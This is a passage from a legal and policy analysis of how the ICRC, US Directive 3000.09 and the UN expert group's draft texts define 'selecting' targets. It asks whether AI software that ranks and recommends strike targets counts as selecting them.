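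Hayir applies the test to five groups of functions, taken from a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute study of 381 weapon systems. Functions such as navigation and refuelling are not critical, because they don't affect how the weapon interacts with its target. Targeting functions are critical. Functions that let systems work together are not yet critical in themselves, though they could become so. Intelligence functions, such as detecting objects of interest and assessing threats, must be judged case by case. Hayir considers them critical when they are an integral part of engaging a target, and notes that threat assessment can sometimes make up most of target development.

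The launcher software would probably be critical on this test if the officer relied on it alone, but it might not be if intelligence staff independently investigated every entry before the officer saw it. Hayir's approach is attractive because it can distinguish these cases, whereas the ICRC's trigger treats them alike as long as an officer approves each strike.

It also makes the approach hard to apply. The same software could be critical in one headquarters and not in another, so a government reviewing it before buying it would have to predict how its officers will behave. The ICRC's definition has a similar problem with approvals that don't materially affect the outcome, but for most weapons a reviewer can tell what triggers a strike by examining the system.

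A function can also matter a great deal to the law without being selection. For example, software that estimates how many civilians a bomb will kill can easily contribute to an unlawful attack if its estimates are too low, but it does not pick the target. Hayir's test is therefore a better argument for regulating machine nomination than for calling it selection. The test also concerns the functions of weapon systems, so it applies to recommendation software only if that software is part of a weapon system.

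Hayir wrongly says that the ICRC always described the critical functions consistently, as acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking targets. The ICRC had moved identification into "select" by 2015 and then listed it separately four days later. If anything, this inconsistency strengthens the complaint about vagueness, since a state that wanted to adopt the ICRC's definition would have had to decide which version to use.

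## The US definition, in which selecting is deciding to engage

US policy defines "target selection" in its glossary, while the ICRC's current papers leave the term undefined. The 2012 entry described it as a decision to engage a target. The 2023 wording is less clear, but the rest of the policy still treats selection as that decision. Most of what recommendation software does comes before that decision.

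### Three kinds of weapon system

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 sorts weapon systems by what the operator does. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets ...", and an operator as a person who operates a platform or weapon system.

An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system lets operators end an engagement before it causes unacceptable damage, but it is still classified as an autonomous weapon. Suppose the launcher software sent an armed drone to the first object on its list unless the officer objected within 30 seconds. The officer could prevent every strike, but the system would be autonomous because no strike would need the officer's decision.

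A semi-autonomous weapon system "is intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. If the software, aircraft and bomb in the launcher example form one weapon system, that system is semi-autonomous as long as the officer's approval counts as selecting the target.

The definitions overlap, because an autonomous weapon is defined by what it can do and a semi-autonomous one by what it is intended to do. A weapon that could choose its own targets, but was intended only for targets chosen by operators, would meet both. The rules on senior review deal with part of this problem, because they exempt a semi-autonomous weapon only if it has no mode in which it is intended to function as an autonomous one. If an army plans to use a setting that sends the first entry straight to a drone, the network needs review even if officers approve every strike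 in the meantime. The rules are less clear about a capability that nobody plans to use.

The 2012 version required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to be designed so that, if communications failed, they would not select and engage targets that an operator had not already selected. The corresponding paragraph in the 2023 version has no such rule. Commanders still need specific approval before they use or modify a weapon in a way that takes it outside the exemptions from review.

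### Two versions of "target selection"

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) defines target selection as a "determination" that forces are going to engage a particular target or group of targets. This is the final-decision reading almost word for word. Software that finds a launcher in a photograph, labels it and gives it a score of 0.93 has not determined that anyone will attack it, because the army can still decide to leave it alone.

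The 2023 version replaced this with "identification of an individual target or a specific group of targets for engagement". Identifying a target for engagement could mean designating it as one that forces will attack, which is the old meaning in different words. It could also mean picking it out as suitable for attack and leaving the decision to someone else, as software does when it puts an object at the top of a list of recommended strikes. On the second reading, the launcher software performs target selection as US policy defines it, and the officer's approval is a further step.

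The first interpretation is more likely, mainly because of the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon. Such a weapon may use autonomy for "identifying potential targets" as long as the operator controls the decision to select. If identifying a potential target counted as selecting it, the machine would violate this condition by doing what the same sentence allows.

Two people who worked on the directive also described its revision as modest. Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote it, told reporters that the revision was "not a major policy change" and was partly meant to clarify the language, according to Breaking Defense (2023). Defining selection as the recommendation rather than the decision would have been a major change, because an operator who approved a machine's proposal would no longer have done all the selecting. Paul Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the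 2012 version, annotated the new text in *NOTEWORTHY* (Scharre, 2023) and found that the core of the definition of an autonomous weapon and the substance of the semi-autonomous one had not changed. The annotations cover the changes Scharre considered most significant, which do not include the new entry for "target selection".

None of this explains why the drafters dropped "determination". They may have wanted a word that suits machines as well as people. An autonomous weapon selects targets by definition, but it is a little odd to say that a munition determines that something is to be engaged. The 2023 text also refers to a weapon's "target selection and engagement logic", which implies that engineers can program selection. If this was the reason, the new wording made the entry easier to apply to a Harpy but also harder to apply to recommendation software. A lawyer arguing that machine nomination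 is selection under US policy could now cite the entry's wording in support, which the 2012 wording did not allow.

### What a machine may do without selecting

The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon lists functions a machine may perform while an operator selects the targets. The table compares them with the launcher case.

| Function | Targets it applies to | In the launcher case |
|---|---|---|
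| Acquiring, tracking and identifying | "Potential" targets | Finding vehicles in the pictures and labelling some as launchers |
| Cueing to operators | "Potential" targets | Showing the list |
| *The operator's decision to select* | Individual targets or specific target groups | The officer's approval |
| Prioritizing | "Selected" targets | Putting approved strikes in order |
| Timing of when to fire | Not specified | Calculating when to release the bomb |
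| Terminal guidance | "Selected" targets | Steering the bomb to the object |

In the US wording, a target is "potential" while the machine is finding it and pointing it out, and "selected" by the time the machine prioritizes it or homes in on it. Selection is the operator's decision in between. Finding launchers, classifying them and presenting them to an officer therefore come before selection, provided that the officer really keeps control of the decision. A very hurried approval may put that control in doubt. The UN expert group's *Rolling text* (2025) also separates these steps, referring to systems that can "identify, select, and engage" a target.

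The United States needs a narrow meaning of "select" more than the ICRC did. In 2015 the ICRC used the word broadly, but only in its definition of an autonomous weapon, and the rest of that definition kept ordinary weapons out. US policy also uses the word to define a semi-autonomous weapon, for which the operator has to do the selecting. A pilot might fire a homing missile at an aircraft that only the radar has identified. If selecting included identifying, the pilot would have done just part of it, and the missile might not qualify as semi-autonomous. It wouldn't be autonomous either, because the pilot intervened. Many ordinary guided weapons could fall into neither category.

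Under US policy, an operator can select either a single target or a "specific target group". The 2023 version defines this as a discrete group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, rather than a general class, such as one model of tank. If an officer orders an attack on a formation of twelve tanks and the munition chooses which tank to hit, the weapon is still semi-autonomous, even though a machine made the last choice among the tanks. The final decision in the final-decision reading is therefore the decision to engage, which may cover several objects.

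Scharre considered this new definition the most significant clarification in the 2023 version, because it affects how much autonomy a weapon can have and still count as semi-autonomous. The definition and the ICRC's trigger give the same result for the officer who approves "anything that scores above 0.9", because that order names only a class of target.

### Ranking targets that nobody has selected

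The list of permitted functions doesn't cover ranking targets before an operator selects them. A machine may prioritize *selected* targets, meaning those an operator has already chosen. For example, if an officer approves ten launchers but has only three aircraft, software may work out which three to attack first. The launcher software instead ranks candidates that no operator has selected, and its ranking affects which of them the officer will select.

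"Identifying potential targets" is a poor description of ranking objects and leaving some off the list, because the software labels objects before it ranks them. In the invented pipeline, it had already labelled 500 objects as military when it left 480 of them off the list. "Cueing" is closer, since putting the best match first can draw an operator's attention to it. But to cue something is to point it out, and it is a stretch to say that software cues targets by keeping 480 others off the screen.

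The best textual basis for letting a semi-autonomous weapon rank candidate targets is the phrase "including, but not limited to", which introduces the list of permitted functions. Ranking is plainly related to engagement, so the weapon may do it as long as the operator retains the decision to select, the same condition that applies to the listed functions.

Some evidence suggests that the drafters saw nothing unusual in it. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) lists "identifying, tracking, prioritizing and cueing targets" among the tasks that armed forces already automated. Prioritizing comes before cueing here, so it presumably includes ranking targets that an operator has not yet seen. The evidence is weak because another list in the same paper puts prioritizing after selecting, as the directive does.

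Reading the list as open-ended fills the gap, but it sets no limit on how much a machine may narrow the choice. Software could reduce 10,000 objects to one and leave the operator only to approve or reject it. That software would have done nearly all the selecting under the successive-choices reading, but none under the final-decision reading.

The two readings conflict less than this suggests, because they are about different choices. When a committee cuts 150 novels to a shortlist of six and a panel of judges picks the winner, the committee has selected the shortlist but not the winner. US policy defines selection as selection *for engagement*, which is like picking the winner. Someone who accepts that definition can still agree that the software selected the candidates.

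This defence of the US position gets weaker as the list gets shorter. With a shortlist of one, the judges can only accept the committee's choice or award no prize. Calling the committee's work mere preparation would then be misleading, even though the judges have the last word. The same is true of software that offers an officer only one object.

### The drafters' example of a pilot and a radar

Scharre and Horowitz explained the reasoning behind the policy in their 2015 paper. They classified weapons by whether a person has decided to engage specific targets, a test that closely follows the 2012 glossary. If a person has decided this, the human is "in the loop". If not, the human is "on the loop" when able to monitor the weapon and stop it, and "out of the loop" otherwise.

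Scharre and Horowitz's closest example to machine nomination is air-to-air combat beyond visual range. A computer identifies possible targets and passes the information to the pilot, who can't see the other aircraft directly or in an image. The pilot considers this information, the aircraft's altitude and speed, electronic signals that help tell friend from foe, and the overall situation, then decides whether to fire. Scharre and Horowitz accepted that many stages of this process are highly automated, but they concluded that a person still decides which targets to engage.

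By the same reasoning, the officer, who even had a photograph, selected the launcher. The radar example is a good argument that relying on a machine to identify a target doesn't mean letting the machine select it. Pilots have relied on radar this way for decades, and few people would say that the radar chose whom to shoot down.

It is less helpful on filtering. The pilot weighs several kinds of evidence about the aircraft in the area, whereas the officer sees eleven objects that software picked out of thousands, each with a score that already combines the evidence. To reason as the pilot does, the officer would need to see what went into each score, and perhaps some of the objects that fell below the cut-off.

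Scharre and Horowitz also write that the person who launches a guided weapon knows the specific targets and has made a "conscious decision" that they should be destroyed. This description is more demanding than the directive, which requires only that an operator has selected the targets. An officer who clicks through a list while talking to someone else may have approved each strike without consciously deciding on any of them.

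Part of the case for the narrow definition is out of date. Scharre and Horowitz argued that a definition covering a wide range of existing weapons is almost certainly wrong, because autonomous weapons "generally do not exist today" and the debate was about future ones. They found only one loitering munition in service that chose its own targets, the Harpy. By February 2025, Russia had deployed the V2U, a drone that can reportedly find, select and attack targets without an operator. A definition can no longer be dismissed just because it covers weapons already in use. The argument was also about what the term should be useful for, and the ICRC reasonably answered that differently because it wanted to study existing weapons.

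### How Washington explains the definition abroad

In a 2024 submission to the United Nations, the United States explained that its definitions focus on people's ability to "rely on the weapon systems to select and engage targets", which it considers the most important issue. The definitions don't depend on how sophisticated the machine's reasoning is, partly because technical criteria could become obsolete. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, a briefing for members of Congress, describes them the same way.

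The US definition differs from the position the United Kingdom took in 2018, when it denied that a gun like the Phalanx selects targets by its own reasoning. Under the US definition, a munition that crudely matches radar signals against a library selects its target, but an advanced AI model that has analyzed a whole battlefield and only recommends targets to an officer does not.

An earlier US statement to the expert group, *Agenda item 5(a)* (2020), relies on the operator's intention. One of its scenarios concerns weapons that autonomously select and engage targets where the operator "has not expressly intended to strike a specific target or group of targets" when activating the weapon. The officer in the launcher case expressly intended to strike a specific object, so the selection was not autonomous. In the same statement, the United States also asks when the law of war allows a decision-maker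 to rely on a machine's assessment that a target is a military objective. Machine nomination raises this question, and a government can ask it without first deciding who selected the target.

An operator's intention is harder to determine when the software is wrong. Suppose the first object on the list is a crane lorry, and the officer has it bombed, believing that it is a launcher. The officer intended to strike that object, but not to strike a crane lorry. One of the directive's main purposes is to reduce "unintended engagements", meaning force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to be targets. Bombing the lorry was an intended engagement if the definition refers to the particular object the officer meant to hit, but an unintended one if it refers to the kind of object. Under the first interpretation, the definition excludes the most typical error of recommendation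 software. The second fits the purpose of the policy better, but the glossary doesn't specify which one applies.

The United States addressed the subject again in a 2025 working paper for the expert group, *The Autonomy Aspect of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, which appears in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2025).

### Which weapons need senior review

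An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary of defense for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering at the first review and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment at the second.

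Four groups of weapons are exempt:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no intended autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles with people in them against sudden or overwhelming attacks;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels;
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some kinds of electronic jamming.

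The last three exemptions cover only weapons used against equipment. An autonomous weapon intended to select people as targets therefore needs the review unless the deputy secretary of defense waives it for urgent military need.

A weapon can count as autonomous and still be exempt from senior review. The Phalanx in automatic mode selects and engages incoming missiles without an operator's decision, but it is exempt because it defends a ship. The label matters most for offensive weapons, which may need two rounds of senior review if they select their own targets but none if an operator selects them.

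When reviewers examine a weapon before development, they check, among other things, whether its design and planned use, including its target selection logic, account for the risk to people and objects that are not targets. Recommendation software poses much the same risk when it mistakes a lorry for a launcher. But these rules don't require any senior official to ask about that risk if an operator approves each strike.

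A semi-autonomous weapon must still pass realistic testing and a legal review, and its interface must make clear which actions the operator performs and which the system performs. The relevant staff must also be able to understand and audit its technology and data sources. These rules would help an officer who wanted to know why the software ranked an object first. However, they apply only to weapon systems, and the 2023 version of the directive added an explicit exclusion for autonomous and semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems. A company selling recommendation software on its own would therefore face fewer requirements under the directive if its product did not count as a weapon system than if it counted as part of a semi-autonomous one.

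### Human judgment without a human in the loop

The directive does not require a person to select each target. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems: No Human-in-the-Loop Required*, points out that the drafters deliberately left out the phrase "human in the loop". They instead required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and a decision made before anyone knows the specific target can meet that requirement.

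One of Horowitz's examples is a future missile fired where communications are jammed. After a commander authorizes the use of force, an operator launches the missile, which nobody can then call back. The missile turns on its seeker, uses computer vision to look for a target and attacks it. Horowitz sees human judgment in both the commander's decision and the launch, and thinks the missile differs from present ones mainly in having a smarter seeker.

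The example shows that human judgment and human selection are separate requirements. If the operator fired at one particular aircraft and used tactics that kept others out of the seeker's view, the operator selected the target and the missile is semi-autonomous. If the operator fired into an area where any enemy aircraft would do, the missile selected the target. Horowitz would find human judgment in both cases, so an official's statement that a person exercised judgment over a strike doesn't establish who selected the target.

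Horowitz adds that senior defence leaders sometimes refer to a human-in-the-loop requirement that doesn't exist. Nuclear weapons are an exception, because the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promises a human in the loop for actions critical to the president's decisions to start or end their use.

The United States has also defended this flexibility in Geneva. At the expert group's session in March 2026, several states wanted binding language requiring "context-appropriate human judgment and control" throughout a weapon's life cycle. US representatives would not accept fixed thresholds that could constrain military operations, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026).

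### The 2026 review and its critics

On 5 June 2026 a White House memorandum, NSPM-11, gave the secretary of defense 90 days to update the directive and required a review every year after that. The deadline passed in early September, but the department does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the January 2023 text is best treated as the one in force.

Noah Tan responded to the memorandum in July 2026 in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, published in Just Security. Tan thinks the definitions are basically sound but should be tighter, and begins with the specific target group. Suppose a brigade sends a swarm of drones to attack a formation of tanks that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. It is unclear whether the drones may hunt for individual tanks that supposedly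 belonged to the formation. Tan says this would arguably break the chain of human judgment behind the original order.

The answer should probably depend on what the drones can recognize. If they have tracked each tank since the officer chose the formation, they are still attacking the group that the officer selected. If they can recognize only the model of tank, they can't tell a member of the formation from any other nearby tank of that model, so in practice they would be attacking a class of target, which the directive does not accept as a specific target group.

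Tan also argues that autonomy depends on policy as well as technical capacity. The Altius, a drone made by the US company Anduril, can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision on each target. Tan concludes that the drone could be an autonomous weapon but is used as a semi-autonomous one. This describes the practice fairly but overlooks the overlap between the two definitions. Tan describes a semi-autonomous weapon as one that "can" only engage targets selected by an operator, whereas the directive requires only that its makers or users *intend* this. A drone that could attack without the operator's decision therefore still meets the definition of an autonomous weapon, even if that intention also makes it semi-autonomous.

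Tan's other main concern is software that plans and carries out several steps of a military task, which some companies call "agentic warfare". Tan is unsure where such software fits in the present categories. The list of permitted functions seems to cover software that only proposes targets and leaves the decision to an operator, but software that also assigns a drone and orders the strike is much closer to selecting and engaging.

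Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande propose a larger change in CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026). They would extend the definition of an autonomous weapon to software that commands munitions, if it can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The launcher software would remain outside this definition because an officer approves each strike. But they also write that the directive should then cover any agent in the military "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction". Recommendation software easily fits this second formulation, though the first would exclude it.

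Neither proposal addresses the wording that matters most for machine nomination. A revised directive could restore "determination" to the entry for target selection, or state whether recommending a target counts as identifying it "for engagement". It could also add ranking potential targets to the list of functions a machine may perform, and might also specify how many candidates the operator must be able to see.

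## The UN draft text, which separates identifying from selecting

The ICRC's 2015 definition and US policy both use one verb, "select", for what a machine does to a target before attacking it. Most drafts from the UN expert group list identifying a target separately from selecting it. Under those drafts, much of what recommendation software does would be identifying. It is less clear whether the rest, such as ranking targets and leaving some off the list, counts as selecting.

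### The successive wordings

The rolling text began in 2024 as the Chair's attempt to combine proposals from many states. According to the group's report for that year, the Chair presented it on the understanding that nothing was agreed until everything was. Sari collected most of the wordings below. The group has formally agreed to only the first and last.

| Version | Functions named | Would machine nomination alone meet it? |
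|---|---|---|
| 2019 conclusions | "identification, selection or engagement" | Yes, read literally, if the software is part of a weapon system |
| August 2024 | "identify, select and engage a target, or support the accomplishment of these tasks" | Yes, under the "support" clause |
| November 2024 | "identify and/or select, and engage" | No, because the software engages nothing |
| May 2025 | "select and engage" | No, for the same reason |
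| December 2025 and June 2026 | "identify, select, and engage" | No, for the same reason |
| September 2026 report | "identifying, selecting, and engaging" | No, for the same reason |

The August 2024 draft came closest to covering recommendation software. Software that finds, classifies and ranks launchers clearly supports selecting and engaging them. The officer's approval would not have excluded it, because software can support a decision that a person makes. But a program that plans fuel deliveries also supports an engagement, and a description that covered both would have had little to do with autonomy. The clause about support was gone by November.

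SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, reads the rolling text as excluding AI-enabled decision-support systems. It adds that some people think the group's mandate covers these systems anyway, because it includes "emerging technologies in the area of" autonomous weapons. On that view, the group could make rules for recommendation software without calling it a weapon.

The choice of verbs matters when the software is connected to a weapon that can attack by itself. Suppose the officer's approval sends an armed drone instead of a crewed aircraft, and the drone attacks the launcher without further instructions. The network identifies the launcher, the officer selects it, and the network engages it. Under the November 2024 wording, identifying and engaging were enough, so this network could have counted as an autonomous weapon even though a person chose every target.

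### Why the group removed "identify" and restored it

At the first session of 2025, delegates spent much of their time discussing what "identify" and "select" meant. The Chair's draft of 12 May then removed "identify". The Chair explained that a system must normally identify a target before selecting it, and that "select" already included identifying. On that understanding, which is the broad reading, the launcher software did part of the selecting when it labelled objects.

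Removing "identify" also made the description harder to evade. When a text joins functions with "and", it covers only systems that perform all of them without a person, so each extra verb gives an army another way to argue that its weapon is exempt. An army could say that its engineers identified the targets when they wrote the profile, so the munition only selected and engaged them. Many delegations supported the shorter text in September 2025 because it left fewer loopholes. Others replied that identifying and selecting are distinct phases of targeting, and worried that the shorter wording would blur the line between autonomous weapons and weapons the group was not discussing.

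The ICRC proposed a compromise at that session. It would restore "identify" and define it as scanning an environment for potential targets and matching people or objects with a pre-determined target profile. To answer the argument about the engineers, a further sentence would keep a system within the description even if a person had set its targets or the parameters of the profile. The text that delegates discussed on 5 September, the last day of the session, included both the definition and this sentence.

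The December 2025 text of the GGE on LAWS kept the verb "identify" and a shorter version of the further sentence, but not the definition. The drafts therefore treat identification as a separate function without defining it. In March 2026 some delegations welcomed the change as a more accurate description of targeting. Others warned that the sentence about parameters could cover existing fire-and-forget and homing missiles.

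According to the Chair's summary of the March session, "identify" was restored to reflect delegations' view that identification is a distinct phase, which strengthens the evidence against the broad reading. But the December text was a compromise that expressly allowed for later changes to the description, including the exclusion of certain types of system. States that thought selecting included identifying did not give up that view by accepting the text.

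The extra verb also affects other provisions. Under the December text, states should review changes to existing autonomous weapons that significantly affect their "target identification, selection, and engagement functions". An army that retrains only the classifier in such a weapon can't easily argue that the change is too early in the process to matter. States should also reduce automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. An officer reading a machine's list of launchers clearly runs that risk, but the measure covers only weapons that meet the text's description of an autonomous weapon.

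### Five meanings of "identify"

Sari found that delegates had used "identify" in at least five senses. Recommendation software identifies targets in some of them but not in others.

Identifying an object, in the weakest sense, means detecting it. The launcher software does this when it separates vehicle-sized objects from the background.

Identifying can also mean matching an object with a stored profile, as in the ICRC's proposal. Sari considers this the dominant sense now, and it describes the launcher software very well. Learned profiles are the one difficulty. The Chair's background paper on the proposal used "pre-programmed" where the text before the group had "pre-determined". "Pre-determined" describes a learned profile better, because nobody programs its exact criterion but training fixes it before the software is used. Neither word fits software that keeps adjusting its profile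 after each strike.

A third sense is confirming that an object is the one somebody already intends to attack. Machine nomination doesn't do this, because nobody has settled on a target when the software produces its list. Either the aircraft crew does it on arrival or the seeker in a guided bomb does it.

Some delegates have used the word for work done before a system is deployed, such as deciding which class of object to look for and building the profile. In the launcher case, the commander and the engineers did this work. Sari says people necessarily perform these tasks, which is true when the profile is a written rule but too strong when the profile is learned.

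Finally, identifying a target can mean legally classifying it as a military objective, which forces may attack. The launcher software doesn't make that judgment, although a label such as "rocket launcher" may nearly settle it.

Some delegations were using the legal sense in March 2026 when they said that restoring "identify" brought the text closer to the principle of distinction, the rule that attackers must distinguish military targets from civilians. But the list is joined by "and", so a weapon must do everything on it to meet the description. If identifying a target meant making a legal judgment by itself, even the Harpy would fall outside the description, because it only compares radar signals with its library.

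In the UN drafts, "identify" most plausibly means matching a target to a profile. The ICRC proposed this meaning, and it explains why the drafters needed to add that a human-made profile does not exclude a weapon from the description. The launcher software identifies targets in this sense. But if identifying means matching, then matching alone is not selecting, because the text lists selecting separately.

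### Selecting as a series of choices

If "identify" and "select" mean different things, selecting can't just mean producing information about an object or labelling it. Sari concludes that selecting, in this narrower sense, must mean committing to one course of action about a target over the alternatives. The successive-choices reading is based on this definition.

Additional Protocol I uses "select" in a similar way. When an attacker could gain a similar military advantage from any of several military objectives, Article 57(3) requires it to select the one where an attack is likely to endanger civilians least. Suppose an army has confirmed two launchers, one beside a school and one in an empty field, and destroying either would help it equally. It must select the one in the field. The army already knows that both objects are launchers, so "select" here means choosing between them.

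The International Criminal Court also treated selecting as a decision in its 2019 judgment against Bosco Ntaganda, a Congolese militia leader. It explained "directing an attack" as "selecting the intended target and deciding on the attack". Sari infers that selecting is an act of the same kind as deciding to attack. The phrase is also slight evidence against the final-decision reading, because it would be repetitive if selecting a target meant deciding to attack it. However, the judges were interpreting a war crime and had no reason to consider targeting software.

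Neither source shows that selection involves more than one choice. Article 57(3) fits the final-decision reading just as well, because it concerns choosing which objective to attack. Sari's case for a series of choices depends on NATO's targeting cycle, in which staff repeatedly choose whether to advance, restrict or drop a target. The choices begin with submitting an object to the candidate target list, continue through nomination and prioritization, and end with the commander's approval.

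If nominating and prioritizing targets are choices, ranking targets can be part of selecting them, even if "selecting" doesn't include identifying. In the hypothetical pipeline, the software identified targets when it labelled 500 objects as military, and selected among them when it cut the list to 20.

Sari counts submission to the candidate target list as a choice, even though it comes before validation. The argument can therefore still apply to the software, which nominates targets before validation, whereas NATO nominates them afterward.

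Ranking is harder to call a choice when the software doesn't remove anything. NATO's staff decide which targets forces will attack first, whereas software that sorts 500 objects by confidence and displays them all only shows the officer which ones look most like launchers. Ranking by military importance is closer to a choice because it reflects a preference about what to attack. Even a confidence ranking can have the effect of a choice if officers start at the top and stop when they run out of time, because an object's position then determines whether anyone considers it. On the successive-choices reading, the same software could therefore count as selecting targets in one army but not in another.

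Mobile launchers usually call for dynamic targeting, where Sari places the choice mainly at the target step, when a commander approves an attack on a detected object. Read strictly, this would make the officer the only selector in the launcher case, but Sari describes the sequence only briefly. Staff who discard one detection and send another forward in the find step also advance some candidates over others, so the same principle seems to apply to them, or to software that does their sorting.

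Sari concludes that selection is not fully automated even in an autonomous weapon, because people make some of the choices before launch. If a Harpy selects targets even though the people who launch it make some of the choices, the officer's choice doesn't by itself prevent recommendation software from selecting them too. The Harpy makes the last choice in one case and the officer makes it in the other, but that choice is the whole of selection only under the final-decision reading.

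### "And" or "or"

The dispute over "and" and "or" is about whether a system must perform every listed function without a person or only some of them. States have not been consistent. Several states, led by the United States, used "or" in 2022. Some of them submitted draft treaty articles in 2023 that used "and" in the preamble but "or" in the second article. At the first session of 2025, supporters of "and" cited the group's 2019 conclusions as a precedent, although the 2019 text uses "or".

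Joining the functions with "and" keeps the description from covering too much. A fire-and-forget missile engages a target by itself, but a person has chosen the target. If "or" joined all three functions, the missile would count as autonomous because it engages the target. Recommendation software attached to a weapon would also count, because it identifies targets, even if a person made every decision to fire. Some states prefer "and" because they don't want an instrument to prohibit or restrict weapons that armed forces already use lawfully.

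Supporters of "or" or "and/or" worry that if a system must identify, select and engage targets to fit the description, an army could evade it by giving one of those functions to a person, even one who merely rubber-stamps the machine's proposals. In an automatically generated United Nations transcript, one delegation describes a case where people only identify targets and a machine selects and engages them. The delegation wanted the wording between "identify" and "select" to keep such systems within the description.

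Sari doubts that this division of labour would make sense. In planned targeting, people and the machine would constantly have to pass information and decisions back and forth. In dynamic targeting, a machine that applied preset criteria to targets people had already identified would in effect be attacking preselected targets.

A munition might select among targets that people have already identified. For example, analysts might confirm ten launchers across a district and load their positions into a munition that decides in flight which one to attack, perhaps based on how well defended each one is. People identified all ten, but nobody decided which one the munition would hit. If a definition says "identify and select", an army using this munition could argue that it is not autonomous because people did the identifying. The argument fails if "identify" also covers the munition's own check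 that a launcher is still there, which is another reason it matters that the draft text leaves the word undefined.

### Targets that people have already determined

Subparagraph 1A of the rolling text, in the June 2026 version, addresses the human contribution. Under its first sentence, a system can be an autonomous weapon even if a person designed, programmed or otherwise determined a set of potential targets or their characteristics. The second sentence excludes a system when the personnel planning, deciding upon or carrying out an attack determine "the specific target or group of targets" that it will engage.

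The Harpy still fits the description because its operators determine only a class of targets. The launcher case falls outside it if the officer's approval counts as determining the specific target. As with the ICRC's newer test, the boundary depends on whether people decided on a particular object. This is consistent with the final-decision reading but doesn't prove it, because subparagraph 1A concerns which systems are autonomous weapons, and an officer can determine the target after software has selected the candidates.

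The second sentence first appeared on 5 March 2026 and referred to personnel who choose the specific target. The June version replaced "chooses" with "determines". The difference could matter when software offers an officer only one object. Saying that the officer chose it is a little strained, because there were no alternatives, but the officer may still have determined that it would be the target. The 2012 US glossary used "determination" for the decision to engage.

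The exclusion also fills a possible gap in the June description, which refers to a system acting without intervention by "a human operating the system". An officer at a headquarters who approves an object on a list isn't obviously operating the drone that attacks it, so on a literal reading the approval might not count as intervention. Because subparagraph 1A includes people who plan or decide upon the attack, the officer's decision can count even if someone else, or nobody, operates the drone.

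However, the exclusion fits awkwardly with a description based on what a system can do. Suppose a drone can hunt for launchers by itself. On Monday an officer gives it a specific launcher to attack, and on Tuesday the officer gives it only a profile and a search area. Its capabilities are the same on both days, but the exclusion applies only on Monday. An official deciding whether to buy the drone can't know how officers will use it in each attack. Classifying the drone by its capabilities and treating the exclusion as a rule about particular uses could reconcile the two provisions, but the June text doesn't say this.

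By September the provision had become paragraph 25A of the group's draft report. The automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) shows that states still disagreed about it on 1 September, three days before they adopted the report.

Norway read the exclusion narrowly. It thought the second sentence covered only a single, highly individualized target, such as a vehicle with a particular licence plate, or a group with a clear common identity, such as one convoy on one road. Enemy combatants A, B and C in different parts of the battlefield would not be such a group, even if the operator had picked out each of them.

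This affects an officer who approves all eleven objects on the launcher list at once. If a separate aircraft attacks each object, the officer has determined one target for each aircraft. If one swarm of drones receives all eleven, and the objects are scattered across the district, the exclusion would not cover the swarm on Norway's understanding. The ICRC's test of what the user knows supports applying the exclusion. Norway's approach makes more sense if its purpose is to stop armies from turning a long machine-made list into a "group" by approving it with one click, but the result is strange when the officer has studied each object carefully.

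States also disagreed about whether determining the target was enough. The Chair's latest proposal required people to determine the moment of engagement as well as the target. Israel opposed this because it thought the essential question was who determined the target. The United Kingdom proposed referring to the circumstances of the engagement instead, and the United States preferred the timing of the attack. Singapore pointed out that nobody can determine the circumstances in advance, since the weather may change or the enemy may do something unexpected. It suggested personnel take the *anticipated* circumstances into account.

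China objected that some weapons have been activated passively since the First World War, so their operators can't know exactly when they will go off. If the exclusion applied only when people determined the moment of engagement, the description would cover many weapons that China does not consider autonomous.

In the launcher case, an officer who approves a strike by an aircraft that will arrive in ten minutes decides both the target and the approximate time of the strike. If the officer instead sends a drone to wait up to six hours for the same launcher to leave a tunnel, the officer decides only the target. Israel's preferred wording would exclude both arrangements from the definition. The Chair's wording might exclude only the aircraft strike, and even that exclusion is doubtful if "moment" means the exact second.

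The drone has more control than the aircraft crew's bomb over when to attack, but that doesn't make it any more of a selector on the final-decision reading. The timing might still matter a great deal legally if a bus full of civilians stops beside the tunnel in the fifth hour. States therefore had a reason to discuss timing, even if "selection" is the wrong word for their concern.

### Sari's case for an inclusive "select"

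Sari would replace the list of three functions with "select and engage", the wording of the May 2025 draft. Selecting would then include both identifying targets and the successive choices that advance, restrict, exclude or approve them. This combines the broad and successive-choices readings.

One argument for an inclusive "select" is that it covers tasks that don't fit neatly under either verb when the text lists identifying and selecting separately. Target development involves both gathering information and deciding which objects to take further. Quality control checks whether existing information is reliable, but neither adds information about the target nor chooses what to do with it. An engineer who builds a target profile makes choices about how targets will later be identified.

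Selecting, on this approach, doesn't cover every important decision in targeting. Choosing a bomb and estimating the civilian harm it will cause both affect whether a strike is lawful, but Sari notes that these decisions concern the means and effects of an attack rather than the target. Software that only estimates civilian harm would therefore not be selecting, unless the army used the estimates to rank targets.

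Sari also thinks the inclusive reading answers the concern about token human approval. It helps, because under that reading a person who gives the final approval performs only part of selection. But the description would still require the system to act without human intervention, and a token approval might count as intervention unless the text excluded it.

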